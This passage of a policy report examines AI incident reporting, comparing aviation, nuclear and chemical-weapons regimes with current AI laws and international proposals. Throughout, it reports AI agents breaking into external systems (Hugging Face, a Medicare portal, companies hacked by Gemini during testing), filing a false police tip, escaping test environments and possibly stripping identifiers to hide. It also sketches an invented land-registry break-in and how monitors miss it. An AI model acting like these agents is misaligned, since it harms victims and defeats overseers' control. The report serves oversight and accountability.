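Compulsory reporting has had a measured benefit in cybersecurity. Wei and Heim describe a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that laws requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. They suggest that the laws may have deterred careless practices. If so, the benefit came from the threat of enforcement, which NASA's system deliberately removes. A government that wants to deter carelessness at AI companies and also have them report candidly may need a separate reporting channel for each purpose.

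### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The FAA's offer is valuable to pilots because a suspension threatens their livelihood. An AI company has no comparable licence to lose, and the waiver would not protect it from private lawsuits. A large developer would also find it hard to meet the condition of a clean record, because it runs so many tests that a second violation within five years is quite likely.

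Anonymity would be even harder to provide. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of many thousands, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models. A report of the attack on Hugging Face would identify the developer even with every name removed. Wei and Heim add that competition discourages AI companies from sharing technical details, and that AI has almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes.

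Engineers could still report as individuals. They would have more to fear from their employer than from a regulator, so they would need protection against dismissal, which the rail agreements can include. NASA's rule on crimes would also cause them difficulties, because a report that an agent had broken into someone's server might describe a crime, and NASA would send such a report to the Justice Department with the engineer's name on it.

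The NTSB's rule on trade secrets is a closer model for AI transcripts than its rule on cockpit audio, because a transcript can reveal how a company trains its models. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited the reasoning that METR could publish. Cockpit audio seldom reveals how a manufacturer designs its aircraft, and is sensitive mostly because it records people's private conversation, sometimes in the last minutes of their lives. Under the trade secrets rule, the NTSB may share a secret with other federal agencies, the relevant committees of Congress, and courts that will keep it confidential. It may also tell the public in order to protect health and safety. It must first let the company comment, unless waiting would be dangerous, but the NTSB makes the decision even if the company objects.

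An AI investigation can involve far more evidence than a cockpit recording. The cockpit recorders described in the 2019 handbook hold 30 minutes or two hours of sound, and a group of experts usually needs more than a day to transcribe it. A group could not go through all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR had at OpenAI and agree on every line.

### What could still transfer

A government could adopt NASA's separation of reporting from punishment by letting AI developers report near misses voluntarily to a body that cannot fine anyone, such as NIST, while requiring them to report serious harm to a regulator. This would meet the Frontier Model Forum's objection to compulsory reports of near misses and still let the government learn about them. By NASA's figures, processing its aviation reports costs about $3 million a year, which suggests that the cost would be manageable. Each AI report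 could cost more to process because it would be longer and more technical.

The 10-day condition would be useful even if the rest of the FAA's waiver were not. The 10 days run from the date when the pilot knew or should have known of the violation. A similar condition for AI companies would make leniency depend partly on how well a company searched its own records. Anthropic, for example, might have had to show that it could not reasonably have found its January break-in before August.

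AI investigators could take custody of the evidence, as the NTSB does. The NTSB copies the whole recording before the airline or manufacturer hears any of it, whereas OpenAI chose the first transcripts that METR saw. An AI investigator could copy the complete logs and then bring in the developer's engineers to explain them, under a rule that nobody may withhold relevant material. The investigator would also decide which passages to publish and when. The UPS case suggests testing any redacted material before release, since AI tools might reconstruct a transcript from charts or summaries that look harmless.

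Aviation investigators also need longer cockpit recordings. Cookson's *Some of Our CVR Data Are Missing* counted 92 airline accidents and incidents between 2014 and 2024 in which investigators could not retrieve relevant cockpit audio. The European Union began requiring 25-hour recorders on newly built large aircraft in 2021, and the United States adopted similar rules in 2024. AI developers can keep logs for far longer, but a rule on log retention should likewise be based on how long investigators need the records.

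## Proposals for reporting to an international AI authority

As of early December 2026, no treaty gives countries common rules for investigating AI incidents, as Annex 13 does for air accidents, and no international body can order a developer to hand over a transcript. Several groups have proposed powerful international institutions for AI, but most focused on limiting what companies train and wrote little about what should happen after an incident.

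### What exists

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, published in February 2025, sets out a common format for incident reports. Its 29 criteria cover matters such as the harm, the people affected and the system involved. Countries that adopt the format can compare reports while still deciding for themselves how to respond. The framework does not require anyone to report, and a government could complete the form without seeing a transcript.

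The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents, compiled from news coverage. OECD's *AI Incidents* describes the monitor and the shared definitions as a way for policymakers to learn from events worldwide. But a monitor based on news coverage can't include incidents that companies keep private. The false murder tip in Philadelphia, for example, could not have appeared there until Anthropic disclosed it, nearly 12 weeks after the event.

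After the summer's break-ins, the President of Finland's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September, backed by 22 leaders and ministers, including those of Germany, Canada, Singapore and Kenya. They want governments to share reports of serious safety incidents, and UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain capabilities.

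The Paris Call followed on 9 November. Its full text, published on Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits governments, researchers and developers to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". The next paragraph is weaker, since the signatories only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious cyber and AI control incidents, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They set no deadline and name no office to receive the alerts.

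However, the declaration covers "precursor signals of serious harm" as well as harm itself, so it could include an event like the discovery of OpenAI's message boards in May, which the state laws would probably not cover. It also promises a public repository of evaluation results, but only for non-sensitive findings, a limit that would exclude most transcripts.

The Dutch text lists nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. By 23 November, President Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the original signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

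On the day Macron gave that count, UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed a summit in Barbados by calling for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted member states to develop it within a year, with independent oversight. He argued that openness about serious incidents and near misses would let countries learn from one another. The UN's own account, carried by allAfrica, says he asked states to "begin discussions". His term ends in December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue the matter.

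Wei and Heim list seven choices the designer of a reporting system has to make. They include who sends and receives reports, which incidents count, whether reporting is compulsory, and what happens afterwards. The Paris and UN texts mostly settle the purpose of reporting and leave the other choices open.

### Proposals for a new body

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, compares four possible institutions. One would build scientific consensus, another would spread access to AI, and a third would carry out safety research. The fourth, an Advanced AI Governance Organisation, is closest to a regulator. It would set standards, help countries apply them, and perhaps monitor compliance through methods ranging from self-reporting to inspection. The paper does not set out a procedure for incidents or specify whether inspectors would read transcripts.

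*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, much as ICAO audits how well states supervise their airlines. Developers would deal only with national regulators rather than with the international body. Other countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from an uncertified country, or to sell it specialised chips. A transcript would therefore normally stay with the developer or its national regulator, though the international body could ask whether the regulator had adequate powers to obtain one.

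The campaign group ControlAI goes further in *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would license large training runs and ban AI systems that can break out of their environments. An international commission would oversee the limits, and a tribunal would settle disputes. Under that ban, the July attack on Hugging Face would presumably have been evidence that OpenAI had built a prohibited system. ControlAI concentrates on preventing such systems and doesn't describe how foreign officials would obtain the records of one that had escaped.

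Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, published a draft treaty in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require countries to declare and monitor smaller runs down to 10²². Large groups of AI chips would have to be in facilities that an international technical body could monitor. The body could also inspect suspicious sites, and its inspectors would see records of training and chip use. The draft has no separate duty to notify another country that an AI agent has broken into that country's systems, though existing models could still carry out such break-ins.

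Of these proposals, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, would make the most records public. It describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040 and makes all AI research public. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that anyone could see roughly what any AI researcher can see, including training code, and could run the same experiments. Under this plan, outsiders could also have noticed OpenAI's message boards, which people working for OpenAI first noticed in May.

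A supplement, *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, compares four options:

- **Total research transparency** publishes the research and gives up on keeping algorithms secret. The AI Futures Project recommends this one.
- **Filtered transparency** lets companies redact some of it, so both the secrecy and the quality of public debate depend on the redactions.
- **Algorithmic security** tries to protect the algorithms even from well-resourced states, and leaves the public unable to discuss the evidence for a model's safety in an informed way.
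- **A shutdown of large-scale AI research** makes research transparency unnecessary. The supplement compares this to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal.

Cotra has worked with filtered transparency in practice. She ran the months-long process behind METR's May 2026 risk report, and companies' redactions limited what the public could learn from it. She was also one of the three people who read transcripts at OpenAI in August. Ryan Greenblatt, another of the three, co-wrote *AI 2040*.

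Total transparency would not cover everything. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, discusses publishing training methods and activity on research computers but treats customers' use of AI differently. An incident that began in a customer's account might therefore stay private. Even if a developer published records of activity on its research computers, a land registry or a police department would not be watching those records, so someone would still have to tell it that an agent had got into its systems.

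The table compares how the five proposals would handle incidents.

| Proposal | Incident reports | Logs and transcripts | Who would read them | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | No procedure | Not specified | Possibly international monitors | Not specified |
| Trager and colleagues | Left to each country | Left to each country | National regulators | Not specified for incidents |
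| ControlAI | No cross-border procedure | Not specified for incidents | National regulators, with international oversight | Not specified for incidents |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | No separate duty | Records of training and chip use | An international technical body | Not specified for incidents |
| AI Futures Project | No separate duty to notify a victim | Open, for research activity | Anyone | Nearly all research records |

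Some smaller proposals deal with reporting more directly. Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* (2026) describes a think tank's July proposal that countries agree on a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) called for common fields in incident reports, a contact point in each country, secure channels for notices, and joint exercises for severe incidents. Microsoft develops AI and would have to follow such rules, but its list is sensible, and governments could adopt most of it without founding a new organisation.

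A deadline and a contact point would not establish why an incident happened. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that even the EU, which OpenAI did notify about the Hugging Face breach, does not require an independent investigation. An international system that only passed on companies' own reports would have the same gap.

### How countries report nuclear accidents

On 28 April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear power station detected radioactive contamination that had come from outside the plant. The Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl accident that evening, two days after the explosion. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later.

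The convention applies when an accident causes, or is likely to cause, a release of radioactive material that may cross a border and affect safety in another country. The country where the accident happened must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and, either directly or through the IAEA, the countries that may be affected. The IAEA passes the information on to the other members. Each country names a contact point that must be available continuously.

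The first notice gives the time, place and nature of the accident. The country then supplies what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather, its measurements, and the steps it has taken to protect people. It sends updates as the situation develops and answers requests for more information as far as is reasonably practicable. The cause may be "assumed or established", so a country does not have to finish its investigation before it reports.

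Recipients may use the information freely unless the sender provided it in confidence. The convention does not provide for inspectors or fines. States may report accidents involving nuclear weapons but are not required to.

A second system, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, collects lessons from less dramatic events. It is run by the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. A coordinator in each country selects events at nuclear power plants that others could learn from, and reports what happened, the root causes and the corrective action. To encourage candour, the agencies let only authorised users in participating countries read the reports, but they publish periodic summaries of the main lessons.

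AI reporting could copy this division, with a quick notice for the affected country and a later root-cause analysis for regulators and other developers.

### How chemical weapons inspectors protect secrets

The nuclear systems rely on information that states choose to send, whereas the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) conducts its own inspections, including at commercial chemical plants whose owners have trade secrets to protect. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a separate annex on confidentiality.

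A country can designate the information it supplies as confidential, and the OPCW classifies that information by how much damage disclosure would do. Staff see only what they need for their work, and they sign secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterwards. A special commission considers alleged breaches that involve both a member state and the organisation.

The convention also lets a country limit what inspectors see during a challenge inspection, which one member can demand at another's suspected site. Under these managed access rules, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking whether particular chemicals are present. Inspectors may choose at random which buildings to enter. If the host refuses full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that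 the thing has no prohibited purpose.

The OPCW routinely inspects declared sites, but no country had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2024, so the rules for the hardest cases have been tested only in practice runs. Countries have also added their own limits. For example, the US Senate made it a condition of ratification that no sample collected in the United States may be sent to a laboratory abroad.

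A similar condition for AI might keep transcripts inside the developer's country. Inspectors could read them there in a secure room and take away only notes that the host had checked for secrets. METR worked under broadly similar terms at OpenAI, although a treaty member could not refuse inspectors as easily as a company could decline to invite METR.

### An incident that crosses a border

Suppose two countries have joined a treaty that combines these features. Treaties bind states and do not usually bind companies directly, so country A has had to pass a law requiring its developers to follow the treaty. A developer in A asks an agent to study house prices. On 1 March the agent finds a password in some public code and uses it to enter the land registry of country B, much as another agent entered Australia's Medicare portal. Nobody at the registry notices. On 20 April, an employee in A reads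 the transcript.

| Invented date | Step | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | The developer concludes that the agent probably reached a real system. It makes protected copies of the transcript, the logs and the model. | The developer knows what the agent did, but not yet whether it copied personal data. |
| 21 April | The developer notifies A's contact point, which notifies B and the international body at once. | B learns which server and password were involved, when the entry took place, and which questions are open. |
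| 22 April | The registry cancels the password and saves its own server logs. | B can see which records the agent opened. |
| 4 May | Inspectors arrive in A and read the transcripts in a secure room. | The inspectors see the agent's actions and reasoning. The developer covers unrelated research. |
| 19 June | The body sends members a confidential report. | Regulators learn the root cause and which safeguards failed. |
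| 20 July | The body publishes a summary. | Everyone learns the lesson, without the password or the passages that reveal training methods. |

The first notice would leave out the agent's motives and could fit on a page. The OECD's criteria would supply some common fields. B would need a confidential version with the server's address, because the authority should not send details of an unfixed weakness to every member.

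The inspectors would begin with the transcript of 1 March, then ask for related ones to find out whether the same agent had tried other government sites, whether earlier runs had used stolen passwords, and whether training had rewarded such behaviour. They could check the developer's account against the registry's logs. If the logs showed 400 records opened and the transcript only 250, either some of the evidence would be missing or another agent would have taken part.

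The published summary could state that an agent on a research task used a leaked password to enter a foreign public registry, opened 400 records and changed none. It could add that the developer's network filter allowed access to any government website, that the monitor checked only for malicious code, and that the intrusion went unnoticed for 50 days. Other developers could use that description to test their own filters and monitors.

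A and B might still disagree about what to do next, as B may want to prosecute the developer or claim compensation. According to allAfrica, Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed at the Barbados summit that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a bank in her country. The treaty could bar the confidential report from lawsuits for damages, as US law does for air accident reports, to keep the developer candid with the inspectors, and B would still have the registry's logs.

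The treaty would also have to specify who decides when governments disagree about the remedy. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes short of destroying one another's computing facilities. It uses the plan's own example, in which a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job and other countries argue over whether to prohibit the method. An incident could lead to a similar dispute. If inspectors found that a training method had caused the break-in, B might want A to ban it while A's companies regarded it as essential. The nuclear notification convention provides for negotiation, followed by arbitration or referral to the International Court of Justice, though states may opt out of the last two.

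### Whether states would report

A government may not want to admit that an AI agent from one of its leading companies has broken into a foreign system, especially if the agent found something useful there. It may also suspect that a rival would exploit the admission. The nuclear convention has no penalty for failing to report, but radiation could help expose a state that concealed an accident. The victim of a break-in by an AI agent may not notice it. In the invented case, A could have suppressed the notice and B might never have known.

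This is a serious objection to any system that accepts reports only from the developer's government. The treaty could reduce the problem by letting companies, victims and whistleblowers report directly to the body. The Paris signatories have already promised secure channels for whistleblowers. The treaty could also require a developer to notify a foreign victim directly and send a copy to the developer's government, so that a cautious ministry could not delay the warning.

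Governments would also want to exempt military and intelligence work, as the nuclear powers did for weapons. An exemption that covered only systems under military control would be tolerable, but a broader one would let a country classify an embarrassing commercial test after the fact.

Membership is a harder problem, because the United States and China have most of the leading developers and neither signed the Paris Call. Without them, the body could still collect reports from victims and cooperating companies, but it could not send inspectors to the places where most of the transcripts are. Trager and colleagues would use trade to pressure countries that stay out. That might work on a country that needs foreign chips, but it would be much less effective against the United States, whose companies design most of them.

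### Whether secrets would leak to rivals

Transcripts can reveal a developer's training methods, and some inspectors would come from countries with competing developers. Secrecy agreements and classifications like the OPCW's would help, but inspectors could still remember a useful method. Chemical inspectors can answer many questions with a yes or no, such as whether a sample contains a banned substance, but finding out why an agent broke into a registry requires reading what it wrote.

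Inspectors may not need to read everything. Most of the questions about the land registry concern the agent's instructions, its actions and its reasoning about the password. The developer could redact unrelated code, and an inspector from a country without a competing developer could check that the redacted parts contain nothing relevant. The chemical weapons rules allow a country to reject particular inspectors in advance. An AI treaty could do the same, as long as some competent inspectors remained.

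The AI Futures Project makes a more radical proposal: publish the research so that rivals have little left to steal. This would remove the commercial objection by removing much of the commercial advantage, so companies would resist it. Even under total research transparency, somebody would have to redact the transcript from the invented case to protect the victim's secrets, because it contains B's password and perhaps the names of property owners.

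I would expect governments to accept the secure room sooner than full publication, and for ordinary incidents it should be enough.

### Whether the body could detect missing evidence

OpenAI's first selection of transcripts for METR had large gaps, apparently by accident. A developer or government that wanted to hide something could deliberately leave much larger gaps.

Random checks can reveal withheld transcripts if inspectors have a complete list of agents' runs. Suppose a developer withholds a share *f* of its transcripts, and inspectors request the transcripts of *n* runs picked at random from the list. The chance that they find none missing is about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If the developer has withheld 5% of the transcripts, a sample of 100 runs will reveal at least one missing transcript more than 99% of the time. If it has withheld 1%, the same sample will reveal none about 37% of the time, and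 inspectors would need to sample about 300 runs to reduce that to 5%. Samples of this size would almost certainly miss a single deleted transcript among millions.

The calculation depends on the list, which the developer would normally compile, so inspectors would want a list from another source, such as the billing records of a company that rents out the computers. The chip monitoring in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft could serve a similar purpose by showing that machines were busy at times for which the developer had supplied no transcripts, but it would not show what the agents did. Victims' logs, like the land registry's, are better evidence about a particular break-in, but only if someone has discovered it.

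Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, and the OPCW oversaw its destruction. OPCW inspectors then spent a decade asking about gaps and inconsistencies in the declaration, and the organisation repeatedly concluded that it could not regard the declaration as accurate and complete. It could not force Syria to answer fully, but it did tell other governments how far they could trust the declaration. An AI body could attach a similar judgement to each report, stating which records its inspectors had checked, what they had checked them against, and how much they had been unable to account for.

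## What the reporting systems share and where they differ

The reporting systems for AI, aircraft and nuclear plants differ in several ways at once, so they are easier to compare point by point. Wei and Heim, who reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, describe seven choices that the designers of any such system have to make:

- the goal, which is either to learn from failures or to hold someone accountable for them
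- who submits reports and who receives them
- the type of incident: safety (AI harms outsiders), security (outsiders attack the AI) or rights
- how far the danger has developed, from a hazard through a situation and a near miss to a harm event
- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory
- whether the reporter is named, confidential or anonymous
- what the recipient does next: share the information, disclose it, audit the company or take regulatory action

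They found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the prospect of a fine discourages candid reports. Their framework doesn't cover how companies document incidents, so the table below also includes content and records. The table is current as of early December 2026 and ends with two older systems for comparison.

| System | Trigger | Deadline and recipient | Required content | Transcripts and other records | Independent investigation | Publication | Penalty |
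|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Injury, death or catastrophe, or deception of the developer that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days, to Cal OES | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved | No power to demand them and no rule on keeping them | None | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
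| New York and Illinois (from January 2027) | As in California | 72 hours, to a state office (in Illinois, also the attorney general) | Brief summary | No rule on keeping them | None for incidents; Illinois requires a yearly audit of the company | Yearly summary, first due in New York in 2028 | In New York, up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU (Article 55 and the Code of Practice) | Serious harm; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under the Code, to the AI Office | Dates, harm, chain of events, model, evidence; later a root-cause analysis | The AI Office can demand information; Code signatories keep incident records for five years | Not required, but the Commission may appoint experts | No duty to publish reports | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
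| US federal guidance | Control incidents and near misses | No legal deadline; NIST, NSA and CISA | Reconstruction of events and root-cause analysis (advised) | Preserved evidence and tamper-resistant logs (advised) | Not required | Advised | None |
| China (generative AI rules) | Illegal content or misuse that a provider detects | "Promptly", to the competent authorities | Not specified | Providers keep records of misuse | Not required | No duty | Under cybersecurity and data laws |
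| South Korea (AI Basic Act) | No trigger tied to a single event | Results of safety measures, to the science ministry | How the company manages risks and monitors incidents | The ministry can demand materials if it suspects a violation | The ministry may inspect | No duty | Up to 30 million won for defying a corrective order |
| US air accidents | An accident or a listed serious incident | Immediately, to the NTSB | Basic facts | The operator preserves the recorders and the NTSB takes them | Yes, by the NTSB | Findings and relevant parts of the transcript | Left to the FAA |
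| Nuclear accidents | A release that may cross a border | "Forthwith", to the IAEA and affected countries | Time, place and nature, then cause and response | No right of access | None | Recipients may use what is not confidential | None |

China's duties mostly concern what a model produces. Providers of generative AI that find illegal content or misuse must stop the output, correct the problem and inform the authorities, according to a July 2025 summary by the Future of Life Institute. Separate rules for deepfake services also require companies to preserve records. The generative AI rules do not apply to an organisation that offers no service to the public in China, so they would not cover a laboratory test like OpenAI's. China's cybersecurity incident rules might cover a break-in. *AI incident reporting*, a review written when those rules were still a draft, predicted that they would include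 harm from advanced models. The final version took effect on 1 November 2025 and gives most network operators four hours to report a significant incident. However, the report must come from the operator of the affected network, which may be the victim.

South Korea's act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires companies whose systems exceed a computing threshold to manage risks throughout each system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. It does not require a separate report of each incident, so the ministry could learn that a company monitors its agents well and still not hear about a particular break-in.

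### Harm and dangerous behaviour

Most of these laws apply late in the development of an incident. In Wei and Heim's terms, an internet connection left open by mistake during a test like the one behind Anthropic's PyPI upload is a hazard. It becomes a situation once an agent with hacking skills is running with that connection. If the agent tries to upload a malicious package and the repository rejects it, the event is a near miss. If somebody installs the package, it is a harm event, the stage at which the three state laws mostly begin to apply.

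Bastians and Herbosch argue that "serious incident" should be read in light of the purpose of reporting, which is to help the authorities identify and reduce systemic risk and to narrow the information gap between companies and government. This reading would let EU law cover more incidents, and the EU Court of Justice does consider a provision's purpose and context as well as its wording. The argument works well for successful break-ins, which the Code already lists, but it would be hard to extend to failed attempts because the definition requires the incident to have led to harm.

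Companies in other industries have exploited gaps in definitions. Wei and Heim describe how US car manufacturers answered unclear requests from the road safety regulator by denying that defects existed or that they affected safety, and one manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the same defects. Some state data breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies failed to report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

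But writing a better definition can take years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed its law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, nobody had settled which incidents a company must report. Australia may try a definition based on behaviour. The government's proposed national standards could require companies to report "rogue AI" incidents, according to *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026). The article was published on 18 September 2026, a week after Services Australia opened OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach.

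### Models in use and models under test

The laws also differ on whether a model has to be on the market. California's applies during training and internal use, South Korea's covers the whole life of a system, and China's generative AI rules apply once a company offers a service to the public. In the EU, companies and the Commission disagree about whether the reporting duty covers models still in testing.

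The Gemini break-ins are a difficult case for any of these rules. According to Fischer and Presta, Gemini hacked the three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. A law that applied only from a model's launch might have missed the incident, and a duty on developers alone would not have covered the tester, as with the UK AI Security Institute's incident.

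Arnold and Llerena expect this gap to grow. The models that developers use internally are usually more capable than the ones they sell and may have fewer safeguards. Developers also increasingly use them to speed up their own research. California may respond first. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, recommends more incident reporting, independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. New duties would need legislation.

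Companies that operate in several places could write one document for all of them. IAPS's *Scaling Securely* points to a proposed common standard for reporting the risks of internal use under the California and New York laws and the EU's Code.

### Summaries, records and investigations

A company can comply with California's reporting rule and leave out almost everything an investigator would want to know. The state's form doesn't cover any of the questions that Arnold and Llerena list as raised by the Hugging Face breach: how hard the test environment was to escape, what prompts and incentives the agents had, how the models differed from the public versions, whether similar incidents had given the developer a warning, and what the developer would change before restarting the tests.

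LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, adds that the state laws do not specify what evidence a developer must keep or what investigation must follow a report. A developer could file on time and delete the transcripts a month later without breaking these laws. The EU's Code has stronger requirements for both evidence and investigation, but the company still writes the explanation of its own incident, whereas the NTSB reaches its own conclusions about an air accident.

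California has recently passed two laws that could help supply outside investigators. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the federal FRONTIER Act bill, describes a plan to pair incident reporting with independent audits. An audit checks whether a company follows its procedures, whereas an incident investigation must explain one failure, often from thousands of transcripts. The same people might do both, but only if the law gave them access to the records.

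### An early proposal and how much of it became law

Researchers proposed much of this before any of the American laws existed. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggested that developers report to government, to one another and to independent experts. All three would receive accounts of harm, near misses, dangerous capabilities and safeguards, but only government would receive details of training runs and unreleased models.

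The central idea, reporting serious incidents to government, is now law in the EU and California, and will be in New York and Illinois from January 2027. The EU requires developers to track and document serious incidents, while Kolt and colleagues proposed that they keep records of every safety incident. The three state laws also require large developers to publish their safety frameworks. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the federal government about large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

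None of these places has made it compulsory to report near misses. None has put the principle of reciprocity into law either, under which only developers that contribute information would receive it, although the Frontier Model Forum's channel works similarly among its members. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also suggested that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith, but no government has adopted that idea. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the proposal, advised California on its November recommendations, so some of these ideas may return.

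### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI published a brief by Zaheed Kara on 18 September 2026 in response to the summer's break-ins. The table lists each recommendation beside the rules it would change.

| Recommendation | What it would change |
|---|---|
| Make companies report near misses | The definitions of a critical safety incident in the three states and of a serious incident in the EU. Under the Code, companies mention near misses only as background to another incident. |
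| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Mainly the EU's exemption for research before release. California already covers these stages but excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | The EU Code, under which the company writes its own root-cause analysis, and the state laws, which require no investigation. |
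| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | No reporting rule in the table requires this. Hugging Face knew it had an intruder for a week before OpenAI identified the agents as its own. |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | The state laws, which have no such rule, and the Code, whose five-year period covers only records linked to an incident. |
| Test safe harbours for early, candid reports | The White House task force's request that agencies be lenient, which has no legal force. |
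| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | The Code requires companies to describe their response, but the EU does not require them to share lessons routinely. The federal guidance only advises companies to strengthen controls. |

The proposal on tracing agents could save victims the most time. If the agent's requests had carried a reliable identifier, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI on the first day. But an agent trying to hide might remove the identifier, so developers would also need to record the addresses and accounts their agents use.

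Independent investigation and mandatory near-miss reporting face the most serious practical objections. Independent investigation would be the most useful change for regulators, but it depends on preserving the evidence. Requiring near-miss reports makes sense only if someone can handle them.

### How to limit reports of near misses

Near misses are far more common than accidents. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and under 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses may occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. At that upper limit, ten harmful AI incidents would come with 3,000 near misses.

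The number of reports depends heavily on where the threshold lies. Anthropic's automated scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for review, but the company had disclosed only four break-ins by September. A duty to report every automated alert would be useless to everyone. A narrower rule could require a report only if:

1. a person has read the transcript and confirmed that the agent tried to go beyond its operator's limits; and
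2. the attempt could have harmed someone outside the company, and a single safeguard or luck prevented it.

A company could combine similar events into one report that states how many occurred, and send these reports every three months with the internal-use summaries that California requires and New York will require from January 2027. Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reporting for less urgent matters, because it gives a company time to deal with an incident before writing about it.

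A false police tip that only a network filter had stopped would meet both conditions. So would an attempt to exploit a flaw in RubyGems, if nothing but the registry's own defences had stopped it. If 700 agents made the same attempt, the company would file one report. A coding agent's blocked request for a harmless web page would not meet the second condition, so the company would not need to report it to anyone outside.

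Companies would still decide which events qualified, and the history of car defects suggests that some would interpret the rule narrowly. An auditor could check for this by reading a random sample of the flagged transcripts that a company chose not to report.

The Frontier Model Forum, which prefers voluntary sharing of near misses, warns that companies will share less if the information they give other developers can trigger a legal duty to report. An engineer who finds a dangerous flaw should be able to warn another laboratory the same day without first asking a lawyer whether the message counts as a report.

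Others also want to combine a small compulsory system with a larger voluntary one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed such a hybrid in 2024 and called it a "federated" framework. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a suggestion that companies must report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, while reporting near misses and operational failures would remain voluntary. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) supported a voluntary federal hub, partly to avoid discouraging valuable uses of AI.

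This division has worked in aviation, and Wei and Heim found that near-miss systems are usually voluntary. But few US railways joined a similar programme, and Google disclosed its break-ins only after a newspaper asked. As a compromise, the law could require companies to report the number and type of near misses, but leave the detailed exchange between engineers voluntary. It could also state that a warning to another developer never creates a reporting duty by itself. Wei and Heim also found broad agreement among researchers that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss, so fines should apply only to companies that conceal near misses.

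### How a small regulator could use preserved records

Companies have a reason to keep fewer records when no rule requires them. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms expecting a lawsuit may deliberately write down less about an incident. A company that keeps every transcript also gives opponents in a lawsuit more evidence to find than one that deletes them, so requiring every company to keep the same minimum records would remove a disadvantage for careful developers.

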